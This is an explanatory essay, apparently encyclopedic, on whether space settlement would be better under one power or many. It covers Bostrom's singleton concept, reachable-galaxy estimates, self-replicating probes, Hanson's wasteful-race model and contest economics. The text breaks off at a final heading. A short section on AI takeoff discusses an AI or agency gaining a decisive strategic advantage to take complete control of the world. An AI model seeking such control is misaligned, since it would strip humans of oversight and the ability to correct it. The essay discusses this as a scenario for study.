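# One power or many in the settlement of space, and what this means for the speed of AI takeoff

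## What is the disagreement about?

Writers on the long-term future disagree about whether, if people or machines they build ever settle other stars, it would be better for them to do so under one controlling power or as several independent ones. The main argument for a single power is that it would avoid waste. Independent settlers would have reason to race one another to unclaimed stars, as the economist Robin Hanson argued using a model, and any resources they burned to arrive first could not be used for anything else. Opponents of a single power argue that it is dangerous to let anyone have that much control.

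Artificial intelligence is relevant to the dispute because a sudden jump in the ability of AI systems is one way a single power might arise. If so, the speed of AI progress could affect how much of the universe anyone puts to good use billions of years from now.

### Singletons and multipolar outcomes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a singleton in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and has effective control over the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory.

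The definition leaves open who the agency is and how it behaves. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine strong enough that nobody could thwart its plans. Some of Bostrom's cases have no ruler. If every advanced culture accepted the same basic values, Bostrom would count them as one agency. A moral code could also qualify if it required its followers to favour one another and they could check who complied. Once enough people had joined, it would be in the holdouts' interest to join too. By the same reasoning, a treaty would count if it bound every power in practice.

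A singleton also does not have to be uniform. It could contain many different groups with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might only guarantee security, so discreetly that people hardly noticed it in daily life. A government of the whole Earth is not a singleton if there are independent space colonies, or aliens, within reach, so a united Earth that lets its colonies become independent would stop being one.

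The alternative is a multipolar outcome, a lasting situation in which several independent powers each control resources and none can overrule the rest. Today's system of states is a rough model. In space, the powers might be nations, companies, AI systems or colonies that have broken away. Even a very long contest does not count as multipolar if it ends with one winner.

Bostrom argued that all singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which parties who each act sensibly on their own bring about a result they would all have preferred to avoid. Arms races are the standard example, and Bostrom's list also includes a race to colonise space. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, but warned that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad."

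### How much is within reach

The resources at stake are finite because the expansion of space is speeding up. Galaxies beyond a certain distance recede so fast that nothing leaving Earth today will ever reach them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that distance as 16.5 billion light years for a signal travelling at the speed of light. The sphere inside it holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe, with between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> stars. Ord put the region's combined starlight at about 4 × 10<sup>46</sup> watts, while humanity now controls about 1.2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts.

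The reachable universe, the region that a probe leaving now at near light speed could ever reach, is almost as large as this sphere. A slower probe that maintains a constant fraction of light speed can travel only that fraction of the distance. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, settlers limited to a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth of the galaxies.

The philosophers Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg obtained lower figures in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) because they assumed that a probe gets one push at the start and then coasts. As the universe expands, a coasting probe loses speed relative to the galaxies it passes. They also counted only bright galaxies. The table compares their results with those from Ord's rule for constant speed.

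| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Reach if coasting, in light years | Galaxies (Armstrong and Sandberg) | Reach at constant speed, in light years | Galaxies (from Ord's figures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 8.3 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 80% | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 13.2 billion | 10 billion |
| 99% | 13.3 billion | 4.1 billion | 16.3 billion | 19 billion |

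*Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) gives a more recent rough estimate of 1 to 10 billion reachable galaxies, or somewhat more including dwarf galaxies. So the number is uncertain by a factor of several even among people who accept the standard cosmological model, in which a constant "dark energy" drives the expansion of the universe. Ord cautions that the limits would need a new analysis if the expansion does not keep accelerating.

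The shrinking of the reachable region gives little reason to hurry. About three galaxies slip out of reach every year, which is only about one part in five billion of the total. A delay of a million years would put about 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, and a delay of a billion years about 20%. Ord points out that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success, or the quality of what settlers did on arrival, by as little as one part in five billion. A power without rivals could therefore take its time. The pressure to leave early comes almost entirely from the thought that a rival might leave first.

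### How one solar system could reach every galaxy

Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that a civilisation not very far ahead of ours could launch probes to every reachable galaxy directly from its home system. If dust made a direct launch too risky, it could first add a few staging points outside its own galaxy. Settlement would then not have to proceed in short hops, with each colony gathering resources for the next. They made this argument to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens if intelligent life is at all common.

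The first step of the plan is to collect energy. Machines on Mercury start with one square kilometre of solar panels, mine the planet, and turn half of its material into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and collectors orbiting the Sun. Each new batch beams power back to the mine, which speeds up the work. If processing and placing each batch takes five years, and only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material off the planet, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, with most of the material removed in the last four.

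A probe is an uncrewed craft that can build an industrial base from local materials on arrival and launch copies of itself. Armstrong and Sandberg reasoned from the example of an acorn, which weighs about a gram and can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. They settled on 30 grams for the part of the probe that has to arrive, including its AI and manipulator arms. Electromagnetic guns or lasers at home would launch the probe, so it needs fuel only to brake. A fusion-powered probe launched at 80% of light speed would weigh 15 tonnes, nearly all of it needed to stop the 30-gram payload.

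The title of their paper comes from this fusion case. Sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies takes about 1.5 billion probes. Each needs 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules, for a total of 1.4 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts. If the swarm turns a third of that into useful power, and the launchers pass on half of what they receive, the launches take 21,600 seconds, or six hours. Fission probes at half of light speed would need only half an hour, though they could reach far fewer galaxies. With a payload of 500 tonnes, the paper's upper limit, the launches would take between about 750 and 11,400 years, which is still very short on a cosmic scale.

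On arrival, the payload would build its own Dyson swarm and send probes to the stars in its new galaxy. Two or three generations of machines would be enough to claim nearly every star that anyone from Earth could ever reach.

The authors call this exploratory engineering, meaning that they ask what known physics permits and what future engineers might plausibly manage. Nobody has built any of the parts. The weakest points, by the authors' own account, are that braking depends on very efficient rockets and that a probe at these speeds cannot survive a collision with a large grain of dust. If large grains were ten times as common as they assumed, probes would have difficulty getting beyond the small group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

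The small amount of energy needed matters more to the question of one power or many than the exact number of hours. A single power could carry out the whole settlement as a side project, and with so few steps between the home system and the last colony, it would have a fair chance of keeping control. But the low energy requirement would also make settlement easier for everybody else. Armstrong and Sandberg expected that smaller groups, such as religious movements or people trying to escape a dominant power, would come closer to being able to launch their own probes as the energy available to the whole civilisation grew. They thought a dominant power might send probes everywhere just to get there first, even if it had no use for the territory.

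### From a race in space to the speed of AI

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff lasts days to months and a slow one years to decades. The speed matters here because it affects how much rivals can do in the meantime. Over ten years they can copy a new system, steal it, or negotiate over its use, but in a week they can do very little. Bostrom thought a singleton could plausibly result if one agency gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI and then used it to stop others from catching up. Writers on AI call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to let its holder take complete control of the world.

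Bostrom argues in his paper that a singleton would avert the race and that a lead in AI could produce a singleton, but he gives no advice there about how fast AI should develop. The connection to takeoff speed comes from an informal online exchange about settlement at close to light speed. It began with a description of probes that gather fuel as they travel and burn it to outrun one another, until they have used a large share of the reachable universe for propulsion. Somebody replied that this might be a reason to hope for a fast takeoff. Spelled out, the reasoning has six steps, and each raises a separate question.

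1. Several independent powers with the means to settle space would race for it. How would such a race use up the resources at stake, and would competition favour settlers who care only about growth?
2. The race would waste much of what the racers are after. How much waste does physics allow? And could settlers defend what they hold? An owner who can hold a galaxy cheaply has little reason to burn it before a rival arrives.
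3. A singleton would not race, since it would have nobody to race against. What else might a single power do wrong with the same resources?
4. A singleton should therefore form before anyone has powerful space technology. Is nothing less sufficient? Common rules might bind independent settlements, and there may be terms that today's powers could agree on before anyone can settle the stars.
5. A fast takeoff makes an early singleton more likely. Would it really leave one power in charge, and could a lead in space industry do so instead?
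6. A fast takeoff is therefore, in this respect, better than a slow one. Do the cosmic stakes still favour speed once the other effects of speed are on the scale?

The person who proposed this qualified the conclusion with "perhaps". The words "in this respect" are just as necessary, because the speed of takeoff also affects whether people have time to notice and correct mistakes in the AI that ends up most powerful.

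The writer who had described the race agreed that it would be terrible, but disliked the idea of a singleton. The writer saw the race as one particular failure, worth studying because its details show what kind of coordination would prevent it. The writer also doubted that "one agent" and "many agents" are different kinds of thing, arguing that humans coordinate well within each mind and badly between minds only by an accident of evolution, and that even a single mind is often in conflict with itself. The proposer then conceded some ground, suggesting that "singleton" might mean a future free of the competitive pressures that push everyone towards results nobody wants.

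I think this repair costs more than it seems to.

If any arrangement that prevents the race counts as a singleton, it is true by definition that a singleton would not race. But then a treaty among a hundred powers also counts, and a slow takeoff might be the better way to get one because it leaves more time to negotiate. If the word means a single government or machine that has pulled far ahead of everyone else, the link to a fast takeoff is much more plausible, but someone still has to show that the milder arrangements would fail. Bostrom's own list of dangers that a singleton formed in advance could prevent makes that harder. The list includes a single state or small group gaining a decisive technological advantage and using it to harm everyone else or to take enormous resources for itself, and a fast takeoff would produce a singleton through that same kind of advantage.

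## How could a race to settle space use up the resources at stake?

The best-known account of a wasteful race for space, *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998), began as an attempt to explain why astronomers see no aliens. Hanson objected that astronomers discussing the question relied on hunches about how advanced societies behave. Some thought life naturally fills every available niche, while others expected that any society that lasted long enough to cross the stars would have outgrown the urge to expand. Hanson let settlers differ in what they want, and asked which of them an observer would find at the edge of the settled region after a very long time.

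### Hanson's assumptions

In the model, space is almost empty apart from "oases" such as stars, which hold the matter and energy that settlers can use. Settlers travel as "seeds", craft similar to Armstrong and Sandberg's probes. A seed that reaches an unoccupied oasis grows a colony there, which later launches its own seeds.

In Hanson's model, whoever lands first keeps the oasis, and nobody can enforce a claim to one that has no settlers yet. Hanson thought such claims would be especially hard to enforce against seeds moving at a large fraction of light speed. Hanson also assumes that settlers' values vary or change over the generations, that each colony is independent enough to act on its own, and that settlement has gone on long enough to sort fast settlers from slow ones. To keep the mathematics manageable, Hanson holds technology fixed, spreads identical oases evenly through space and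 ignores differences in how hard they are to defend. Most of the results still hold when a later part of the paper allows for several kinds of oasis.

This selection takes many generations of fairly short hops. Sandberg (2018) noted in *Space races* that a civilisation that launches directly at distant galaxies goes through only a few generations, so selection has much less opportunity to act.

### Why the front moves as fast as it can

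The central quantity in the model is the number of surviving seeds that each colony sends on to the next generation:

G = R / (C × A)

R is the amount of resources a colony can use for seeds at launch, after building the launch facility. The longer the colony has been growing, the larger R is. C is the amount of resources needed to launch one more seed, which depends on the seed's speed and its "hardness", or ability to survive the trip. R divided by C is the number of seeds launched. A is the number of seeds that must be launched for one to arrive on average. It rises with distance because seeds can break down or collide with dust or cosmic rays on the way.

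If settlers at the front had a G of 2, some of them could launch a little sooner, or aim a little further, and still have more than one surviving seed each. These settlers would pull ahead, multiply and become the new front, where the same thing would happen again. This stops only when no faster strategy keeps G at 1 or more. The front therefore moves at the highest average speed at which settlers can just replace themselves, counting the years they spend at each oasis as well as the years in flight. However many seeds a colony at the front launches, on average one survives to found a new colony.

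In this made-up example, every seed flies at half the speed of light, and half of the remaining seeds die in every ten light years of flight. A colony can launch 4 seeds if it waits 50 years, 1,024 if it waits 100 years and 8,192 if it waits 200 years. Its growth slows as it runs out of the best materials. For each launch date, the table gives the longest flight that still leaves one survivor on average.

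| Years before launch | Seeds launched | Length of flight, in light years | Years per generation | Average speed (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 20 | 90 | 22% |
| 100 | 1,024 | 100 | 300 | 33% |
| 200 | 8,192 | 130 | 460 | 28% |

Of these three groups, the one that launches after 100 years leads the expansion. It loses 1,023 of every 1,024 seeds. A more cautious group could launch the same number of seeds but send them only 90 light years, so that two survive. Its numbers would double every generation, but its average speed would drop to 32% of light speed, and after 100,000 years it would be about 1,200 light years behind.

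The "burning" in Hanson's title refers to how a colony at the front puts everything it can raise in its first century into seeds, nearly all of which are lost in flight. This can happen even if nobody wants it. There may be many settlers who would rather build something lasting, but they are not at the front.

In the model, a colony would also use a lot of resources to make its seeds tougher. In the example, a group of seeds that were twice as tough would lose half its number every twenty light years instead of every ten, so 32 tough seeds would do the work of 1,024 plain ones. A colony would gain by switching as long as a tough seed took less than 32 times the resources of a plain one.

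Launching too early is also a mistake. Hanson found that, with a constant risk per light year, colonies at the front wait to launch until their growth has begun to slow, as in the example. If the first settlers followed similar strategies, they would not leave the Solar System in earnest until economic growth here had started to slow. So even an all-out race need not begin as soon as somebody can build a seed.

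### What the fire leaves behind

Small differences in launch dates and speeds will make some seeds fall behind the front. Hanson cared a good deal about what the settlers who fall behind do, because most of the settled universe will eventually lie far behind the front. As these settlers find more and more of the oases ahead already taken, each generation stays longer at its oasis before launching, accepts poorer kinds of oasis, and puts more resources into finding out which places are still free. In the version of the model where hardness is fixed, they also send out more seeds at lower speeds.

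Laggards never settle down, because Hanson assumes that they keep the preferences of their ancestors at the front and also want to get as far forward as they can. The model sets a minimum growth rate below which an oasis is not worth their time, and it limits the share of oases that anyone occupies to less than 100%. If launching seeds has damaged the local economy, anybody left at the oasis wants to leave as soon as possible.

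The result is a region with few inhabitants and a great deal of unused material. Popular summaries in which a race burns everything omit this. Hanson compared the settlement wave to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Projects such as collecting most of a star's light or mining the star itself might take too long to benefit anyone in a hurry. Hanson needed his account to leave most material unused because the sky looks unused. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light.

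If such a wave had passed Earth, the resources that allow the fastest growth should be missing from our neighbourhood, perhaps with rubbish in their place. Far away, there should be a wall of fresh activity where the front is now. In his summary of the paper, posted to a mailing list in March 1998, Hanson adds "large numbers of used-up oases and crashed seeds" to these signs.

The paper does not estimate what share of all resources the race would use up, and the share could be tiny. If the colony in the example lived on starlight, its century of growth would use at most a hundred-millionth of the energy a star like the Sun gives off over its lifetime of about ten billion years. A colony that could turn matter into energy quickly would use far more. The formula is the same in both cases, so the model can show that settlers at the front use everything they can gather in time, but not that this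 is most of the resources that exist.

How much the race wastes also depends on who comes next. Hanson noted that a slower wave of settlers with different preferences might follow the first and use what it left. If the second wave started from the same place and moved at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, it would cover less than half the volume, because 0.79 cubed is about 0.49. Hanson thought the neglect of such slower waves was perhaps the most serious gap in the analysis, and it is a very large gap when judging waste. If patient settlers can arrive later and live off the remaining resources, the race wastes only some time and the resources that were easiest to use. The loss is much greater if nobody comes, or if the region is too dangerous or too depleted to restart, even though most of the matter is still there.

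The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a different doubt on the same mailing list. He suggested that if large regions cooperated internally, the pressure for speed might apply only along their borders, leaving the interiors relatively untouched. Hanson replied in March 1998 that he doubted the interiors would stay untouched for very long, but that somebody would have to work out a model to see.

### Life at the front

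Hanson returned to the subject ten years later in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), a chapter about life a million years from now. He gives the same argument in words and describes how these settlers would live. Their lives would be "hardscrapple", meaning hard and without luxuries. Colonies at the front would grow as fast as they could, with no thought for the state of the oasis after the seeds had gone, and would put almost no resources into anything that did not speed up growth or travel. Hanson compares their lives to those of most wild animals and of the many people in history who had barely enough to live on. The settlers might still find value and happiness in such lives, as people in the past did.

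In the chapter, the settlers' speed depends on their circumstances. On a curved front there is more space ahead than behind, so settlers would slow down a little to let more seeds survive. They would also slow down at the edge of a galaxy, where there are fewer oases to stop at, and would value dwarf galaxies as places to restock. Settlers who had fallen behind would give up a safe, middling speed for a small chance of catching up. Hanson also expected parasites and predators that lived off the other settlers.

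A group of colonies and their descendants might also cooperate by forming what Hanson calls a thread, a long volume of space running from some earlier settlement up to the front. Its members would shut out strangers and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. Crowding would then cause losses only at the thread's surface, which would make the race more efficient and bring it somewhat closer to Wei Dai's picture. But the threads would still compete for a share of the front, and the fastest would gradually take more of it.

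The largest change from the 1998 paper concerns the regions far behind the front, where Hanson now allowed for a few colonists who drop out of the race and stay put. Selection against this habit is weak, so a lineage that occasionally diverts a tiny fraction of its resources to it can remain competitive at the front for a long time. Even if only a few oases kept some inhabitants, these could grow and resettle their neighbours, and the region behind the front would change from dead and empty to "lively and full".

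This weakens the case that a race wastes most of the resources it passes. The waste would then be only what the racers at the front burned, and their descendants would get the rest. Those descendants could have almost any aims, since the race would not have selected for how they behave once they stop racing.

Hanson claimed only that the chapter's assumptions have at least a 5% chance of fitting at least 5% of our descendants. The chapter also lists conditions that the shorter argument leaves implicit: seeds cannot reliably cross a million light years in one voyage, neighbouring oases gain little by developing together, and no strong central government holds settlers to a common standard until the front is too far away to control. A stable government that did so could slow settlement as much as it liked. Hanson declined to call this future good or bad, saying it would depend on the realistic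 alternatives.

### Probes that copy themselves in flight

The online exchange that tied the race to the speed of AI takeoff began with a post, *Relativistic Colonization*, that proposes another way to use up resources. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes spend nearly the whole journey switched off. The post argues that this is wasteful, and that a probe could instead gather matter and build copies of itself as it flew, so that a swarm reached the target. The swarm would settle a galaxy all at once, while an inert probe would have to land, build and launch again.

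That could make up for a late start. The author supposes that inert probes leave first and arrive 20,000 years ahead of the swarm. When the swarm arrives, the probes' offspring can have spread at most 20,000 light years from where they landed. The galaxy may be 100,000 light years across, so the swarm gets most of it.

The swarm could also carry a working society of AIs or simulated people, who would do research along the way. If they learned how to speed up from 99% to 99.9% of light speed, the swarm would save about nine million years on every billion light years of travel. The fastest swarm gets first use of whatever lies ahead, so each swarm has a reason to put the resources it gathers into going faster.

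Speed makes the gathering itself more expensive. The gas and stars along the route are nearly stationary from the point of view of the galaxy, so the swarm has to bring any matter it wants to keep up to its own speed. To do that, it must throw something backwards with equal momentum. In the best case it turns part of the matter into light and fires all of that light backwards. If v is the swarm's speed as a share of light speed, conservation of energy and momentum then gives

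stationary matter used per kilogram kept = √((1 + v) / (1 − v))

At 90% of light speed, the swarm uses 4.4 kilograms of matter for each kilogram it keeps. The figure rises to 14 at 99%, 45 at 99.9% and 141 at 99.99%. At the higher speeds, about half of the original energy leaves as light, and most of the rest becomes kinetic energy, which the swarm cannot use for anything else while it keeps going.

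Anyone who came later would find the matter gone or moving fast in the wrong direction. The author therefore feared that perhaps most of the reachable resources would end up as rocket fuel, for ships that exist mainly to work out how to go faster. Because time passes slowly aboard a ship near light speed, the inhabitants would also experience little time there. The author was unsure whether the race would leave behind a vacuum, useless heat or something others could still use, and later said the energy in the exhaust was one reason the outcome might be less bad than it looked.

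A commenter replied that the plan is self-defeating, because a probe that picks up matter must either accelerate it or stop to collect it, and both take so much energy that the probe would lose time. The commenter thought a Bussard ramjet, a proposed engine that scoops up thin gas in space and burns it as fuel, might work, but doubted that it would beat Armstrong and Sandberg's methods. The author answered that a swarm could make full stops rarely enough to keep its average speed above 90% of light speed. Rivals would then compete mainly to make fewer stops.

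The commenter also pointed out that going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes an extraordinary amount of energy but increases speed by only 0.9%, so a detour past stars for fuel that makes the route 1% longer would cancel the gain. The author agreed that sideways movement matters a great deal at such speeds, but did not know whether the best route would include any detours or could rely on the dust and dark matter straight ahead. Rivals on the same route would still have a reason to outrun one another.

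Gas between the stars has a density of about 10<sup>−21</sup> kilograms per cubic metre, the figure Sandberg uses, so a swarm with a scoop one metre square would collect about one kilogram from straight ahead in crossing a galaxy 100,000 light years wide. At 99% of light speed it could keep about 67 grams of that, enough for about two of Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram payloads. A magnetic scoop thousands of kilometres across would collect far more, but there is much less gas between galaxies. The plan depends on either very large scoops or consuming stars, and the post does not explain how a swarm could take a star apart as it flew past.

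Other designers try to avoid the same gas. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* treats it as a hazard, allows 10 to 50 tonnes of shielding and other equipment for each tonne of payload, and plots a course through the emptiest regions. A swarm that relies on the gas has to fly where it is densest. These objections make copying in flight a weaker basis for the argument than Hanson's colonies, which gather their resources at rest. The author thought that coordination would also be substantially easier if the fastest possible craft turned out to be much slower than light, because settlers would have time to send messages back and forth.

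### How much would rivals spend?

Economists have a general theory of contests, in which rivals spend resources to win a prize that would exist anyway. *The theory of contests* (Corchón, 2007) surveys its uses, including lawsuits, lobbying and war. In the standard version, named after Gordon Tullock, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. The formula also covers a prize that rivals divide in proportion to what they spend, which is closer to a race for billions of galaxies.

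Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth 100. If each spends 25, each can expect half the prize and a net gain of 25. If one raised its spending to 36 while the other stayed at 25, its expected share would rise to 59, but its net gain would fall to 23. Cutting its spending to 16 would reduce its expected share to 39 and also leave a net gain of 23. Neither rival can do better by changing its spending alone, so 25 each is an equilibrium. Yet both would be better off if they spent nothing and split the prize.

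When n equal rivals compete for a prize V, each increases its spending until one more unit would bring in just one more unit of the prize. Each then spends (n − 1)V/n<sup>2</sup>, for a total of (n − 1)V/n. That total is half the prize for two rivals and nine tenths for ten. The last column of the table changes one assumption, explained below.

| Rivals | Each spends (prize = 100) | All spend together | Each has left | All spend if selection rewards beating rivals |
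|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| 3 | 22 | 67 | 11 | 100 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 100 |

The standard model assumes that each rival cares only about its own gain. In a long race, strategies may instead spread because they do better than the others, even if everyone ends up poorer. Hurting a competitor then helps a rival as much as a gain of its own, so rivals spend more. *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation* (Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger, 2018) shows that, with n rivals, this selection raises each one's spending to n/(n − 1) times the usual level. When every rival takes part, their total spending equals the value of the prize, however many there are. A colony at Hanson's front is in much the same position, since it spends all it can raise and leaves, on average, one successor.

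The total that rivals spend depends as much on how strongly extra spending improves the odds of winning as on the number of rivals. Corchón gives the total as ε(n − 1)V/n, where n is the number of rivals, V is the value of the prize, and ε measures how strongly spending affects the odds. In the standard case ε equals 1, and two rivals together spend 50% of the prize. If ε were 0.1, they would spend 5%. In a race for space, ε depends largely on how much more territory a settler gains by burning more fuel, which could be very little because of the physics of travel near light speed.

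The other assumption is that the rivals are equal. If one of two rivals needs only a tenth of the resources that the other needs for the same effort, Corchón's formulas imply that they use up about 17% of the prize between them, and the stronger one wins ten times out of eleven. An unequal race therefore wastes much less than a close one. Having one power well ahead might provide some of the saving that people expect from a singleton, even if that power could not overrule the rest.

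A race for space fits the model well in several ways. Nobody owns the prize at the start, and no power recovers its fuel or lost seeds, whether or not it wins. Using these resources creates no new galaxies. Each power also has a reason to keep using them if the others stop.

The standard model's treatment of the prize fits space less well. In the model, a prize twice as large draws twice the spending, but a power almost as happy with a thousand galaxies as with a billion has little reason to spend much on the difference. *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests* (Dickson et al., 2022) shows that when the value of winning more falls off steeply enough, rivals can spend less than the usual share on large prizes and overspend on small ones. The prize in space is as large as any could be, so spending depends heavily on whether the rivals want as much of it as they can get. The model also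 fixes the size of the prize in advance, while a swarm that gathers fuel in flight would use up the resources it was competing for.

The model differs most from a real race in setting no limit on the rivals' budgets, which is why two rivals can spend half the prize. At the start of a real race, everyone together would control one star out of at least 10<sup>21</sup> within reach. If they burned the entire Solar System to get ahead, they would use up less than a billionth of a billionth of what they were racing for. A race can consume a large part of the reachable universe only if settlers keep spending what they win on winning more throughout their expansion. That makes sense for them only as long as the extra fuel still gives them a useful lead.

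## How much could such a race waste, given the physics?

Nothing can travel faster than light, so each extra unit of fuel gives a racer a smaller additional lead than the last. Sandberg calculated how quickly these gains shrink for settlers at technological maturity, when nearly every physically possible useful technology exists. The calculation assumes that such settlers can turn matter entirely into energy and that whoever claims a star keeps it.

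### What extra fuel buys

Suppose a group turns a fraction f of its mass R into probes and the rest into energy to launch them. Launching a mass m takes energy (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ, the Lorentz factor, is a moving object's total energy divided by its energy at rest. The factor is almost exactly 1 at everyday speeds and grows without limit near the speed of light. The probes weigh fR in total, so setting the launch energy equal to the energy available gives

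(γ − 1) × f × Rc² = (1 − f) × Rc²

R cancels, which leaves γ = 1/f. The Lorentz factor also equals 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the speed, so

v = c√(1 − f²)

If a rich group and a poor group divide their mass between probes and fuel in the same proportion, their probes reach the same speed, but the rich group launches more of them. To launch the same probes with ten times the Lorentz factor, a group needs ten times the matter.

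The table shows this for a journey of a billion light years, ignoring the expansion of space. The last column includes the fuel a probe needs to stop.

| Share of mass made into probes | Lorentz factor | Speed (share of light speed) | Journey, in millions of years | Lead over the row above, in years | Matter used per kilogram delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 86.6% | 1,154.7 | – | 7.5 kg |
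| 0.1 | 10 | 99.5% | 1,005.0 | 150 million | 200 kg |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99.995% | 1,000.05 | 5 million | 20,000 kg |

A racer that has reached the speed in the table's last row can save at most another 50,000 years, however much matter it uses. A fast probe arrives later than a light signal, and the delay in years is roughly the distance in light years divided by 2γ², where γ is the probe's Lorentz factor. Using ten times as much matter per probe therefore cuts the remaining delay by 99%. At γ = 10<sup>8</sup>, the delay over a billion light years would be less than two seconds.

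A small lead can still decide who gets a galaxy. If the first to arrive keeps what it claims, a lead of 50,000 years gives a probe's offspring time to spread through a good part of a galaxy the size of the Milky Way. So shrinking leads don't stop a race, and the waste depends on the resources the whole fleet uses.

Most of the volume of a sphere lies near its surface, so a settler in a hurry to reach everything should spend most on the farthest targets. In Sandberg's plan, nearer probes fly more slowly and all of them arrive at the same moment. With the fastest probes close to light speed, the plan puts 27% of the mass into probes and 73% into energy, for an average Lorentz factor of 3.7. On those terms, one Solar System would pay for about 54,000 tonnes of probe for each of 10<sup>22</sup> stars. (The figure printed in the paper is a tenth of that, apparently through a slip in arithmetic.)

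### What limits the speed

A perfect braking rocket, which turns its fuel into light and fires it forwards, starts out 3.7 times as heavy as its payload at a Lorentz factor of 2, and about 20 times as heavy at 10. The launchers have to accelerate the fuel as well as the payload, which is why the last column of the table grows with the square of the Lorentz factor. Less efficient rockets need far more fuel. With the exhaust speed that Sandberg gives for fusion, delivering 30 grams at a Lorentz factor of 10 requires a probe of about 2.5 million tonnes. Settlers could avoid carrying much of this fuel by braking with a magnetic sail, which drags against thin gas, or on very long journeys by letting the expansion of space slow the probe.

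Dust can destroy a fast probe. Sandberg supposes that this happens when a grain hits with more energy than holds the probe's atoms together, about 66 megajoules per kilogram for diamond. A typical grain between the stars weighs about 10<sup>−15</sup> kilograms, and by this rule a 30-gram probe could survive hitting one at a Lorentz factor of 20,000. A grain of 2.5 micrograms would destroy the same probe above 13% of light speed. To survive that grain at a Lorentz factor of 10, a probe would have to weigh about 31 kilograms. Astronomers are unsure how common such large grains are, but they may be more common than older theories allowed.

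A group can also send spares, but the number of launches needed grows exponentially with the number of fatal grains a probe would meet on an average trip, so it soon goes from a few to impractically many. With one fatal grain, about three launches are enough to expect a survivor. With ten it takes 22,000 launches, and with fifty about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>.

Gas in space also strikes a fast probe like a beam of protons. At a Lorentz factor of 2, the beam delivers about 46,000 watts per square metre, more than thirty times as much as sunlight at Earth. By Sandberg's estimate, a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at a Lorentz factor of about 12, and a rod one metre long with a front of one square centimetre would reach it at 96. Shields might help at the lower end, but probes made of ordinary matter would probably reach their top speed somewhere in this range.

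The microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, sets a much higher ceiling. *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (Yurtsever and Wilkinson, 2015) puts it at a Lorentz factor of about 10<sup>8</sup>, where the radiation hits the probe hard enough to create pairs of particles. By the paper's formula, the radiation also pushes back with about 0.16 newtons per square centimetre, which would slow a 30-gram probe with a one-square-centimetre front at about half of Earth's gravity.

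### Racing a known rival

Sandberg finds that when two groups from the same civilisation race and each can see what the other is doing, the richer one wins everything. It sends the same probes to the same places as the poorer group and spends its surplus on speed. Suppose the poorer group launches at a Lorentz factor of 2 and the richer has 10% more matter. The richer group's probes then fly at a Lorentz factor of 2.2 and finish a billion-light-year trip 32 million years earlier. The poorer group could send faster probes to a few good targets, but the richer one could do the same and still arrive first.

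The poorer group then has little reason to race. In the contest model, even the weaker side gets something for its spending, but here it gets nothing and would do better to keep its matter or bargain with it. The poorer group would have a chance, though, if launches were secret and targets were chosen at random. It would also have a chance if both fleets had reached a speed limit, since the richer group could no longer use its surplus to make its probes faster.

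A small gain in speed can cancel a head start. A later ship overtakes an earlier one if the wait is shorter than L(1/v<sub>1</sub> − 1/v<sub>2</sub>), where L is the distance and v<sub>1</sub> and v<sub>2</sub> are the speeds of the earlier and later ships. Over a billion light years, a gain of one billionth of light speed justifies waiting a year. Sandberg suggests that rational rivals might all wait until their technology stopped improving, at which point the richer group would win. The poorer group gains nothing by waiting for that, and may do best to launch early and in secret. The benefit of waiting is also limited, because once probes fly at a Lorentz factor of 100, no later ship can make up more than 50,000 years over a billion light years.

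A group can sometimes reach a distant target sooner by gathering resources nearby first. In Sandberg's example, the target is 200 light years away. The first group has 80% of the Solar System's resources, flies straight there at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. The second can reach only 55% of light speed, so flying straight there would take it 361 years. If it first settles nearby stars and pools their resources for a single flight, it can arrive after 214 years. It arrives before the first group only if it spends between 7 and 40 years gathering resources.

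The example leaves out the time needed to turn a captured star system into launch energy. Armstrong and Sandberg earlier estimated this at about 40 years, which would eliminate the second group's 26-year margin. Over millions of light years, such a delay would hardly matter. The first group also makes a serious mistake by ignoring the nearby stars, which it could have reached first.

A single power on Earth would still be in a race if aliens were within reach. Sandberg advises such a power to aim for the distance at which the two civilisations' territories would start to meet, because most of the contested resources would be around there. If civilisations are so rare that they would meet only beyond the edge of the reachable universe, a single power has no reason to hurry.

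### The bill for the whole fleet

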